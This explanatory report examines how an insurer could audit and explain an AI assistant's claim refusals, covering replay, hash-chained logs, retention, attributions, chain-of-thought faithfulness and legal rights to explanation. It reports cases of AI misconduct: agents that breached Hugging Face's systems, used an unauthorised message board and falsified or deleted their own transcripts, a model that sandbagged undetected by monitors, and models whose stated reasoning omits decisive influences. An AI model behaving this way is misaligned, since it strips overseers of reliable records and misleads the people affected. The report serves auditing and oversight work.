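These fixes don't help if the provider has changed the model. An insurer that uses a provider's model may not notice an update, and the provider may later withdraw the old version. Seyedkazemi Ardebili regards rerunning an old request on a changed service as a new experiment rather than a reproduction. The insurer should record the exact version, if the provider discloses it, and ask how long that version will remain available. A company that runs its own model can keep a copy, but it also needs the old software it ran with.

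A run is even harder to repeat when the assistant uses tools. *Accuracy and Cost Claims Do Not Survive Re-Execution in Agentic VideoQA* (2026) points out that outside services may return different results the second time, and that one changed result can affect every later step. Storing the tool results solves this problem as long as the assistant makes the same calls as before.

The insurer doesn't need exact replay if it has saved the original output and can run the claim many times. If the assistant refuses the claim 30% of the time, a single rerun has a 70% chance of approving it, and that approval might look like evidence that the recorded refusal is false. A hundred reruns would show that both answers are common.

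### Detecting changes to the record

The insurer keeps the evidence against itself, so the claimant might suspect that someone has altered it. A tamper-evident log lets an outsider check. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder combines standard methods in four steps:

1. It calculates a 32-byte hash of each record. In practice, nobody can find a different record with the same hash.
2. It includes the hash of the previous record in each new one, forming a hash chain. A change to one record then breaks its link to the next.
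3. At intervals, it arranges the latest hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then pairs and hashes the results until one value remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the final value is its root.
4. It publishes the root where the operator cannot change it, in this case on a public blockchain.

The insurer can prove that the burst-pipe record is the original by giving the auditor the record and the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree. The auditor combines them and checks that the result matches the published root. A tree covering all the day's 10 million interactions has 24 levels, so the hashes take up only 768 bytes, and they reveal nobody else's claim. Websites' security certificates already rely on public logs of this kind. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a proof for a log of 80 million events took up only 3 kilobytes.

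The publishing step is essential because an insurer that held the only copy of the chain could change a record and recalculate every later hash. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same point about logs that operators run themselves, which may reveal tampering but still require outsiders to trust the operator. The root can go on a blockchain, but Bindschaedler and colleagues think a timestamping service or a public log may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have agreed in advance whom to trust.

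The recorder takes little computing time, storage or money to run. In tests on simulated agents, it added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, and it detected every edited, deleted or reordered entry. If each interaction counted as one event, the insurer would need eight minutes of computing time and 5 gigabytes of storage a day. Publishing a root after every 100 events cost $2.30 per 100,000 events, or $230 a day at the insurer's volume. The insurer could publish once an hour for a few cents a day, but an intruder would then have up to an hour to rewrite the latest records unnoticed.

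A valid chain proves only that nobody has changed the records since the insurer published the root. If the assistant recorded the wrong policy version, the chain preserves that error. It also cannot reveal an interaction the assistant never recorded, and Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their aims.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses an invented example to show how a second, independent record can help. A firm states that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The auditor narrows this to emails with attachments and compares the agent's own log with those of the mail gateway and the server that issues approvals. For one email, all three logs agree. For another, the agent logged that a user had clicked to confirm, and the gateway delivered the email, but the approval server has no matching approval. If that server's log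 is complete, this one case refutes the firm's statement. For a third email, the approval server's log was lost in a storage migration, so the auditor cannot determine whether a person approved it.

The insurer could likewise have its policy database log the text it supplies for each claim, and its mailing system log every letter it sends. If the mailing system sent 200,000 refusals and the assistant recorded 199,990, at least ten records are missing. Staff should also check for letters that the assistant recorded but nobody sent.

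### How much to keep and for how long

An interaction with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens contains about 10 kilobytes of text, including the retrieved passages. If tool results, settings and staff actions double the total, the insurer produces 200 gigabytes of records a day, or 73 terabytes a year. If one interaction in ten also includes 5 megabytes of photographs, they add another 5 terabytes a day.

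Even so, storage is affordable. At an assumed two cents per gigabyte per month, storing a year's text and photographs would cost about $38,000 a month, compared with about $300,000 in model fees. Privacy is the stronger reason to delete records. After a year, the insurer would hold records of 3.65 billion interactions, many with addresses, bank details or medical histories, and a single theft could expose them all.

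Laws set minimum periods for some records, but beyond those the insurer has to decide which later questions it wants to be able to answer. The table compares three simple policies, using the automated reviewer that flags about 51,000 interactions a day:

| Policy | Full records held | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Everything for 30 days | 300 million | Investigating any complaint or fault that comes to light later |
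| A random one in 1,000 for five years | 18 million | Reconstructing nearly every individual claim |
| All flagged cases for five years | 93 million | Measuring the failure rate, or finding failures that the reviewer missed |

If a third of complaints arrive after 30 days, the first policy leaves staff with no record for about 370 of each day's 1,100 complaints. The random share is nearly useless to those claimants, but it contains 960,000 interactions from any 96-day period, enough for an auditor to estimate that period's failure rate to within 20%. The flagged cases include 950 of each day's 1,000 failures, but the burst-pipe refusal might be among the 50 that the reviewer misses. An insurer that kept only the flagged cases could not test a better reviewer on the cases its old one had passed.

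The insurer can combine all three. After 30 days it would keep the flagged cases, the complaints and the random share, about 62,000 interactions a day or 0.6% of the total. It should mark which records it chose at random, because otherwise nobody could use them to estimate the failure rate. It could also keep all refusals until the deadline for complaints has passed. If it refuses 200,000 claims a day and people have a year to complain, it would hold 73 million more records, but the woman with the flooded kitchen could have her refusal reconstructed in month 11.

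The insurer could also keep a short index entry for every interaction, which might contain only the claim number, the outcome and the versions of the model, prompt and policy text. At 512 bytes an entry, the index would take less than 2 terabytes a year. If engineers discovered an outdated text two years later, staff could find everyone whose claim it had affected, but they would have to ask those people for details that the insurer had deleted.

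Encryption can limit what auditors see. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, each event has its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of 1,000 can receive three keys and read only those events. This protection depends on cooperation, because a court that obtained the key for a whole batch could open every event in it. The chain contains only hashes and basic details such as times and tool names, so the insurer can delete the sensitive text without breaking the chain. But hashes aren't always anonymous, since anyone can recover a date of birth from a plain hash by trying every possible date.

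### When several firms hold the evidence

The calculations so far assume that the insurer has the whole record. Suppose instead that the insurer rents the assistant from a software company, which uses another firm's model and a third firm's document search. The insurer has the claim and the letter, the software company has the prompt, the search firm knows which text it returned, and the model provider knows which version answered. The claimant can complain only to the insurer, which has none of the evidence about the outdated text. Piernot notes that this is common, and that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks what it needs to do so.

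*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh) argues that usually no single party can see all the components and how they interact. In their example, an employee tells a company's support chatbot that he feels overwhelmed. One system retrieves his recent messages about deadlines, another classifies the case as a mental health crisis, and a third writes a response to the supposed crisis. The result is a formal report about what may have been a moment of stress. Each component might look reasonable to the firm that runs it, so an investigator would need to follow the message through all of them.

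When several firms each hold part of the record of an interaction, the gaps in their records compound. If each of four firms keeps what is needed for 95% of interactions, and the gaps are independent, the full record exists for only 81%. An outcome can also be reconstructed only until the first firm deletes its part. An insurer that keeps its records for five years cannot replay a claim from several months ago if the model provider deletes its records after 30 days.

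The insurer can prevent much of this by contract. It could require each supplier to attach the same identifier to its part of an interaction, keep that part for an agreed time and hand it over when someone disputes the outcome. It would be simpler for suppliers to return the model version and the retrieved text with every answer, so that the insurer can store them itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder links each delegated task to the entry in the requesting agent's log, which helps when two firms disagree about who asked for what. But publishing hashes doesn't oblige a supplier to disclose the records behind them, so the firms still need an agreement on access.

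### Reconstruction from 70,000 messages

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the results of an inquiry by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a contractor for the nonprofit Redwood Research. According to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. If each item took a minute to read, three people working full time would need about ten weeks to read them all.

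The investigators used AI models to help analyse the material, but Hjalmar Wijk of METR said that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and often accepted the agents' own reasoning (The Indian Express, *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*). *Audit Without Verification* (2026) found a similar problem in an experiment in which AI models audited chains of other agents. The auditing models were much worse at identifying where an error had started when a report included an earlier agent's mistaken conclusion, although the evidence was otherwise the same. An insurer that uses a model to reconstruct disputed claims should probably withhold the assistant's own account of its decision until the model has examined the policy and the claim.

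The agents had also found ways to falsify, edit or delete their own transcripts. Logs that the agents could not access would have been more reliable evidence, and Zhao wants a record from someone other than the agent for the same reason. A hash chain could have exposed changes to existing entries, but not entries that were false when an agent wrote them.

The inquiry depended on OpenAI for access. The Indian Express reports that the company set the terms, allowed the investigators into its offices for only a few days and limited their review to the week of the attack, although the agents had been active for two months. OpenAI's own report covers the whole period in less depth. The most detailed independent account therefore contains little about how the behaviour developed.

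Before the inquiry's results came out, METR had asked for broader powers that would let outside experts run the models involved and analyse their training data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the proposal. Messages can establish what the agents did and in what order, but investigators have to rerun the models with different instructions or safeguards to find out whether the agents would still have done the same.

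## Explaining single outcomes in large numbers

Even if reruns show that last year's policy text caused the burst-pipe refusal, the insurer does not know how the model got from that text to its answer, or how much other facts in the claim contributed. Several methods are meant to explain this, but they differ greatly in cost and in how much anyone can trust their results.

An explanation can sound convincing and still be wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg proposed in 2020 that an explanation is faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) distinguishes unfaithful explanations that include something that did not drive the answer from those that leave out something that did.

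### Dividing a score among the facts of a claim

Feature attribution divides the responsibility for an output among the parts of the input. The best-known version uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to share out the winnings of a game among cooperating players. Suppose the assistant scores each claim from 0 to 100 and refuses any that scores below 50. A typical claim scores 70, and the claim for the flooded kitchen scored 20. It differs from the typical claim in three ways: the policy text excludes the damage, the amount is high, and the claimant made another claim last year. Staff run the assistant on all eight combinations of her features and typical ones:

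| Features taken from her claim | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 70 |
| Policy text | 40 |
| Amount | 60 |
| Earlier claim | 66 |
| Policy text and amount | 24 |
| Policy text and earlier claim | 36 |
| Amount and earlier claim | 56 |
| All three | 20 |

If v(S) is the score when the features in the set S come from her claim and the rest are typical, the Shapley value of feature *i* is:

average of v(S with *i*) − v(S), over every order in which the features could be added

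Here S contains the features added before *i*. The policy text lowers the score by 30 if staff add it before the amount and by 36 if they add it afterwards. Each happens in three of the six possible orders, so the Shapley value of the text is −33. The same calculation gives −13 for the amount and −4 for the earlier claim. The three values together account for the whole difference of 50 points.

The number of combinations doubles with each added feature, so twenty features have more than a million. Nobody could test every combination of words in a 2,000-token claim, so software tests a sample. If 1,000 runs are enough, an explanation costs about $1.

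The result depends on what "typical" means. If the insurer compared her claim only with others handled under last year's text, the text's Shapley value would be zero because the text would be the same for every claim. The typical score would be 40, and the values for the amount and the earlier claim would be −16 and −4. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the new comparison would make the amount look like the main reason for the refusal. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every such method depends on choices of this kind and that people who publish attributions should disclose them.

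One of these choices is how to treat a missing feature. Software can replace it with a value from another claim, which may create absurd cases, such as a $9,000 claim for a stolen bicycle lamp. It can instead average over real claims that share the known features. This avoids absurd cases but may attribute an effect of water damage to the claim amount, because water damage claims tend to be large. The two approaches agree only if the features are statistically independent.

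Attribution methods often disagree about the same output. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six methods on four datasets. Sarpong and Commey report that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means that two methods ranked the features identically and 0 means that their rankings were unrelated. Of the practitioners interviewed for the study, 84% said they had met such disagreements in their work, and they had no principled way to resolve them.

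*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) argues that the methods disagree mainly because they measure different effects, rather than because some are worse than others. In the burst-pipe claim, replacing only the policy text raises the score from 20 to 56, so a method that changes one feature at a time gives the text 36 points instead of 33. Neither figure is wrong, but the 36 is more useful to the claimant because it means that the assistant would have paid her claim if it had used the right text. *Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025) reports that a German court has ordered a credit bureau to disclose this kind of figure for each item of data.

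When explanations disagree, a company can also choose the one it likes best. Bauer and colleagues warn that a lender could select reference data that hides how much an applicant's gender lowered her score. *AI Epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2025) describes a 2023 experiment by Laberge and colleagues in which an attack of this kind reduced the apparent importance of race by 90%. The model's outputs remained just as discriminatory, but a fairness audit based on the attributions showed far less bias. An auditor should therefore choose the reference cases herself and compare outcomes between groups without relying on the attributions.

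### What would have changed the outcome

Software can search for counterfactuals, the changes that would have led to a different outcome. Bauer and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose credit score of 640 is too low for a loan. A program called DiCE searches for altered versions of Bob's application that would score above 700. It might find that the bank would approve him if he earned 60,000 a year instead of 40,000, or if he used 30% of his available credit instead of 85%. DiCE looks for changes that are small, differ from one another, and produce the desired outcome.

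For the burst-pipe claim, the table of scores already shows that the assistant would have paid if it had used the current policy text, but not if the amount and the claims history had both been typical. With 20 features that each have one alternative value, testing every change to one, two or three of them takes 1,350 runs and costs $1.35. An outsider could run these tests without access to the model's internal workings if the insurer let her submit altered claims.

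Counterfactuals are the easiest explanations to check, because staff can make the change, run the assistant enough times to allow for chance, and see whether the outcome changes. But a single refusal can have many true counterfactuals, and most of them may be unhelpful. Bauer and colleagues point out that a bank could tell applicants to earn more without disclosing a counterfactual that reveals illegal discrimination. The insurer might find that the assistant would have paid if the claimant had described the damage as storm damage, which is true but would help only a claimant willing to lie.

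The claimant also needs to know about facts that the insurer supplied. A tool that varied only her answers on the claim form would miss the change that mattered most, which was a different policy text. Advice about the future is even less reliable. If Bob spends two years raising his income to 60,000, the bank may have a new model when he applies again.

### The model's own account

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This is by far the cheapest kind of explanation, since 500 tokens of reasoning cost an extra 0.06 cents per claim. For the burst-pipe claim, the assistant might write that the policy excludes burst pipes, so the insurer should refuse. The record supports that account. But a model can write a plausible reason that had little to do with its answer.

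Researchers usually test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by planting a hint. Suppose staff copy a valid claim and add a note to the copy that a colleague suspects fraud. If the assistant pays the original and refuses the copy, the note changed the outcome, and faithful reasoning would mention it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports a similar test of 12 models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Chen and colleagues had earlier used the same kinds of hint and found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

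The higher figures are encouraging, but even the best model left out the decisive hint in a tenth of cases. Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. Acknowledgment also depends heavily on the kind of hint. In a study of logic puzzles that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

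Claimants would probably see even less than these figures suggest, because companies usually show customers the answer but not the reasoning. Using keyword searches, Young found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning and about 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and nobody had asked the models to list what influenced them. Either way, a customer who read only the answer would usually not learn about the hint.

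A model's stated reasoning can also fail to explain why it answers the same question differently from one run to the next. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared pairs of responses to the same question. When the two answers were opposite, their reasoning was 96% as similar as when the answers matched. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning changed significantly along with its answer. If the assistant refuses a borderline claim in 30% of runs, its reasoning may look much the same whether it pays or refuses.

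An auditor can test stated reasoning without planting anything. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) proposes checking whether the reasoning is sufficient to determine the answer and whether the answer depended on it. For the burst-pipe claim, staff could edit the reasoning to say that the policy covers burst pipes, then let the assistant continue. If it still refuses, it probably based its answer on something other than the stated reasoning.

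The newest models may make this method less useful. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that others can learn less about its behaviour by reading its reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the technical documentation as calling the decrease "substantial". Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. In some tests, it deliberately underperformed without the monitors noticing.

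These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so they are weak evidence about how Astra would explain an ordinary insurance claim. OpenAI also found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning, and found that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions. OpenAI still concluded that auditors need methods that do not depend on the chain of thought.

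Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which can pass information through the same layers repeatedly before the model writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune that they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard. Without one, an update that makes a company's model more capable could also remove the easiest source of explanations for what the model does.

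### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also study the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that detects one piece of information in this internal activity. The insurer could run the model on 1,000 claims whose retrieved policy covers the damage and 1,000 whose policy excludes it, then train a probe to tell the two groups apart. Applied to the burst-pipe claim, the probe might classify the damage as excluded with 98% confidence. A trained probe takes very little compute to run, but it needs access to the model's internal activity and detects only what the developer trained it to detect. It also cannot establish that the model used the information. To test that, staff would have to alter the relevant activity and see whether the answer changed.

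Attribution graphs try to trace the whole path from the input to the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied them to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in five steps:

1. They trained a replacement model to imitate the original's internal activity with 30 million features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept.
2. They ran a prompt and calculated how strongly the active features influenced one another and the answer.
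3. They removed features and links that made little difference to the answer.
4. A researcher grouped the remaining features by meaning.
5. They suppressed groups of features in the original model to see whether its answer changed as the graph predicted.

One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". There was also a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used the intermediate step, and reading its output alone could not have provided that evidence.

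Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. Even those graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. They also don't explain the model's attention patterns, which move information from one part of the text to another. For an insurance claim, a graph might therefore show that an exclusion led to the refusal without showing why the model picked out that clause from a long policy.

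The method also takes a lot of skilled work. Anthropic estimates that a person needs a few hours to understand the graph for even a prompt of tens of words, and a claim with its policy text is far longer. At two hours each, the graphs for the day's 1,100 complaints would take 275 people a full eight-hour day. If a quarter of the graphs gave useful insight, as in Anthropic's tests, each useful explanation would take eight hours of work.

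Automation has since made the grouping step much cheaper. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model group the features, at about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a dense one. On 100 questions like the one about Dallas, it found the intermediate step in 97. They also produced 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia and had another model choose the ten most promising. People who reviewed the ten found two interesting. In one, features related to rivers were active before the model had mentioned any water, apparently because it was about to name a fork of a river.

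All of this work used a small model, Gemma-2-2B, and simple prompts. On arithmetic, the automatic labels were too coarse to capture what the model was known to do. *ADAG* (2026) describes another automated system, which also checks its own interpretations and is intended for larger models. Automatic labels do not make a graph faithful, so someone still has to test it by altering the original model. Many companies cannot do this. Anthropic's public tools (2025) work on open-weights models, so an insurer that rents a closed model would depend on the provider.

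If the insurer refuses 200,000 claims a day, the costs compare as follows:

| Method | One explanation | 1,100 complaints | 200,000 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, 1,000 runs | $1 | $1,100 | $200,000 |
| Counterfactuals, 1,350 runs | $1.35 | about $1,500 | $270,000 |
| Stated reasoning, 500 tokens | 0.06 cents | 66 cents | $120 |
| Attribution graph, grouped by hand | 2 hours | 2,200 hours | 400,000 hours |
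| Attribution graph, grouped by a model | 60 cents | $660 | $120,000 |

Running the assistant for all decisions costs $10,000 a day, and calculating Shapley values for the refusals alone would cost 20 times as much. The insurer could afford any of the automated methods for complaints. To explain every refusal, it would be strongly tempted to rely on stated reasoning, but the faithfulness of that reasoning varies greatly between models and kinds of influence.

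### Thousands of false explanations a day

Once the insurer explains every refusal, the explanations have their own failure rate. A rate of 2% would be good by the standards of the hint experiments, although those looked only at cases in which a hint had changed the answer. With 200,000 refusals a day, 4,000 people would then receive a false explanation, four times as many as are wronged by the assistant's decisions. Most of them would have had their claims correctly refused, so they would not lose money they were owed, but some would waste time correcting a fact that had not affected the decision.

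False explanations do more harm when the refusal is also wrong. A faithful explanation of the burst-pipe refusal would let the claimant catch the assistant's mistake by reading her policy. Suppose the insurer instead has a second model write the letter and tells it to justify the refusal from the current policy. The second model finds no exclusion for burst pipes, so it cites the one for gradual damage. The letter looks more accurate because it quotes a clause that is in her policy, but it leaves out the assistant's actual reason, which was her best clue to what went wrong.

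Hardly anyone would notice a false explanation. The staff would need 40 days to read one day's explanations. Claimants can't check them either, because they don't know what the assistant would have done with different facts. Complaints are therefore an even less reliable sign of false explanations than of wrong outcomes.

Insurers can reduce the risk by using a few standard sentences, because lawyers can check 20 templates once but nobody can check 200,000 individual letters. But a true template can still be useless. "Your policy does not cover this type of damage" is the correct reason for the assistant's refusal of the burst-pipe claim, but the same sentence might go to 60,000 other people that day. Bauer and colleagues ask whether consumers will be satisfied with explanations that are accurate but generic. The claimant has good reason not to be, since she cannot learn from the sentence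 which policy text or clause to check.

A better template would have blanks for the policy version, the clause and the date of damage, which software would fill from the record of the decision instead of asking the model. A message such as "We applied clause 12 of the 2025 policy" would be no harder to send, and it would show a customer with a 2026 policy exactly what to dispute.

### Testing a sample of explanations

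An auditor can measure how often explanations are false in much the same way as she measures wrong outcomes, and with far fewer cases. If 2% are false, the earlier formula gives a sample of about 4,700 to estimate the rate to within 20%, compared with 960,000 cases for the assistant's own failure rate. She could proceed as follows:

1. She defines failure in advance. For example, an explanation is false if changing the reason it gives lowers the chance of refusal by less than 20 percentage points, or if it omits another fact that would lower the chance by at least that much.
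2. She draws a random sample of explanations that the insurer has already sent. If the insurer generated new ones for the audit, it could use a more careful method than it uses for customers.
3. She runs each claim 100 times unchanged, then 100 times with each of 20 facts changed separately, including facts that the insurer supplied, such as the policy text.
4. She compares the results with the reasons in the letter.
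5. She plants hints in copies of other claims, such as a note about suspected fraud, and checks whether the explanations mention those that change the outcome.
6. She reports the share of false explanations for each template and type of claim as well as overall.

Steps 3 and 4 take 2,100 runs per explanation, or about $2.10, so the whole sample costs about $10,000, as much as running the assistant for a day. The overall rate could look low even if one of the 20 templates is bad, so she should also test at least 300 letters from each template. If she finds no false explanations among 300, she can be 95% confident that the template's rate is below 1%.

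The test can be unfair when two reasons are each enough for a refusal. Suppose a claim arrived after the deadline and also concerned excluded damage. Changing either fact alone leaves the refusal in place, so the test would judge a letter false even if it truthfully gave both reasons. The auditor can avoid this by changing the stated reasons together. With 20 facts there are 190 pairs, so testing every pair in the whole sample would take nearly ten times as many tests as changing one fact at a time, but she could limit this to letters that fail the simpler test.

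She also has to test whether people can use the explanations, because a set of templates could be accurate and still not help readers. She could give readers a letter and the policy, then ask them to predict what the assistant would do if one fact in the claim changed. Readers told only that the policy "does not cover this type of damage" would do little better than guess, while readers who knew the clause and the policy version should do much better.

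### One explanation for many failures

The insurer can sometimes explain hundreds of failures more easily than one. Suppose its staff read 5,000 flagged cases in a day, confirm 93 failures, and find from the records that 37 of them used the same outdated policy text. That text was used in 0.1% of all interactions, or 10,000 a day. Its share of the failures is about 400 times its share of interactions, so it is an obvious possible cause.

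Staff can test the suspicion by running all 10,000 interactions ten times with the old text and ten times with the current one, at a cost of $200. If the 93 failures are representative, the outcome should change in about 400 of them. The insurer can then correct those outcomes and tell each person what happened, and these people might include a woman who never complained. The pattern thus lets staff explain individual outcomes for about 50 cents each, and engineers can remove the cause.

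But this approach helps only people whose failures share a cause that someone has found. The other 600 failures that day may have dozens of causes, some of which affect only one claim each. The flagged cases may also be unrepresentative, because the automated reviewer has blind spots. And a person whose claim used the old text may not be one of the 400. If the assistant refuses her claim with either text, she learns only that the old text made no difference.

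Attributions can also be more informative in large numbers. Bauer and colleagues point out that gender can contribute differently to two women's credit scores, because its effect depends on everything else in their applications. A single attribution is therefore weak evidence of discrimination, while an average over thousands of applicants can reveal a systematic effect. That average would give an applicant grounds to demand an investigation, but it would not show how much her gender had lowered her own score.

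### AI epidemiology

Tempest-Walters proposes predicting failures from population data without looking inside the model, an approach inspired by medicine. In the 1950s, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill used statistics to link smoking to lung cancer, decades before other researchers worked out how smoke damages DNA, and governments acted on the statistical evidence.

The proposed software supports experts who receive recommendations from an AI system. For each recommendation, the software records the question, the answer and the stated justification. It rates how serious the case is, how well the answer follows the institution's guidelines and how accurate it is. It then records whether the expert overrode the recommendation, what the expert did instead and, where possible, the outcome. When a new recommendation resembles earlier failures, the software warns the expert. In one invented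 example, experts had overridden 71% of 3,000 similar recommendations because the recommendations broke the rules on which patients to refer.

There is very little evidence for this system. In the only test with an outside expert, an eye doctor examined the software's entries for three cases and agreed with 17 of 18. The reported reliability of 0.89 for the ratings means eight agreements out of nine. The test shows that software can fill in the form for a few cases, but not whether the ratings predict failures. Tempest-Walters acknowledges that testing that would require at least 500 cases. A second demonstration used a chess problem in which GPT-2, an old model, recommended moving a pawn that White did not have. Attribution unhelpfully identified "king" as the most influential word, while the proposed method identified the illegal move. But Tempest-Walters rated the move by hand and made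 up the population statistics. Tempest-Walters also appears to have a commercial interest, since the proposed protocol and the paper's contact address share the name Logia.

The insurer would also have difficulty learning from human overrides, which are a poor measure of failure when failures are rare. In the earlier example, reviewers of random cases wrongly reversed about 200 correct outcomes for every failure they corrected, so a system that learned from their overrides would mostly learn to predict their mistakes. Tempest-Walters recognises that experts' errors could become entrenched and suggests correcting them with real outcomes. That may work for a loan, which the borrower either repays or does not, but after a wrongly refused insurance claim, often nothing happens that would reveal the error.

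Even a version that worked perfectly would give an individual only probabilities. Suppose it showed that the assistant gets one in 1,000 claims wrong under reworded policies and about one in 11,000 other interactions wrong. A claimant with a reworded policy would know that her risk was about 11 times as high as other people's, and that the assistant had probably handled her claim correctly.

The pattern is much more informative once she knows that her outcome was wrong. If a group's risk is R times the ordinary risk, and the group's distinguishing feature causes the whole difference, then (R − 1)/R of the group's failures would not have happened without that feature. With R = 11, this is 10/11, or 91%. The new wording is therefore very probably why a wrongly refused claimant in this group was refused, though about one in 11 such claimants would have had a wrong outcome anyway. Similarly,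 epidemiologists can estimate how likely it is that smoking caused a particular smoker's lung cancer, but they usually cannot prove it. The insurer can learn more about an individual claim by rerunning it with the current policy.

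## Rights to an explanation and an appeal

The insurer can rerun a disputed claim for a few cents, but it may not want to. Many laws leave it to the person affected to start the inquiry, by asking why the decision went against them or asking for a person to review it. The organisation has to examine only the cases that people bring. This greatly reduces the insurer's work, since it refuses 200,000 claims a day and receives 1,100 complaints.

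What the woman with the flooded kitchen can demand depends on where she lives and on how the insurer reached its decision:

| Law | Decisions it covers | What the person can get | Does it cover the burst-pipe refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Articles 15 and 22 | Those made solely by automated means, with serious effects | An explanation and human intervention, on request | Yes, if the assistant decided alone |
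| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Those based on a listed high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision, on request | No, the list omits household claims |
| US credit rules | Refused credit, whoever or whatever decided | The principal reasons | No |
| Colorado's 2026 act | Those that automated technology materially influenced, in areas including insurance | A description within 30 days, then correction and human review on request | Yes, for people in Colorado |

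### What Europeans can ask for

Article 22 of the GDPR generally forbids decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles the person to a copy of their personal data and to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

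In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, made it much harder for companies to use the word "solely" to avoid Article 22. Before then, a credit bureau could argue that it only calculated a score, and a bank that its employee made the decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to make, keep or end a contract. By similar reasoning, an insurer whose staff approved refusals in 1.2 seconds each would find it hard to argue that people had made the decisions. But if its staff read the policy and formed their own view, Article 22 would probably not apply.

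The CJEU's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settles much of what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The company that made the assessment, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and disclosed a score that suggested her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that she was entitled to more information. The company gave her nothing further, the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, and CK had to sue again. An expert appointed in that case thought she needed the formula, the value she received for each factor, and a list of scores from the surrounding year to check that the company was telling the truth.

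In February 2025, more than five years after CK had won, the CJEU confirmed that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A company cannot meet this duty by sending a complex formula or describing every step, because neither is concise and intelligible, but it must still provide an explanation even if its system is complicated. For credit scores, the court suggested it could be enough to tell the person how much different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides case by case how much the person may see.

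The burst-pipe claimant could rely on the words "actually applied", because the insurer actually applied last year's policy. But the judgment concerns the use of personal data. A letter might tell her how a smaller repair bill or a different claims history would have changed the result, similar to what the court suggested for credit scores, without mentioning the outdated text. The better reading is that the text was one of the principles the insurer applied, so a letter that left it out would be inadequate. A court could order the insurer to reveal the text, but only if the claimant suspected that the letter was incomplete and sued.

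Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that people make on the basis of a high-risk system's output. It gives the affected person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation using the system, unless other EU law already provides that right. High-risk systems include those that assess creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance.

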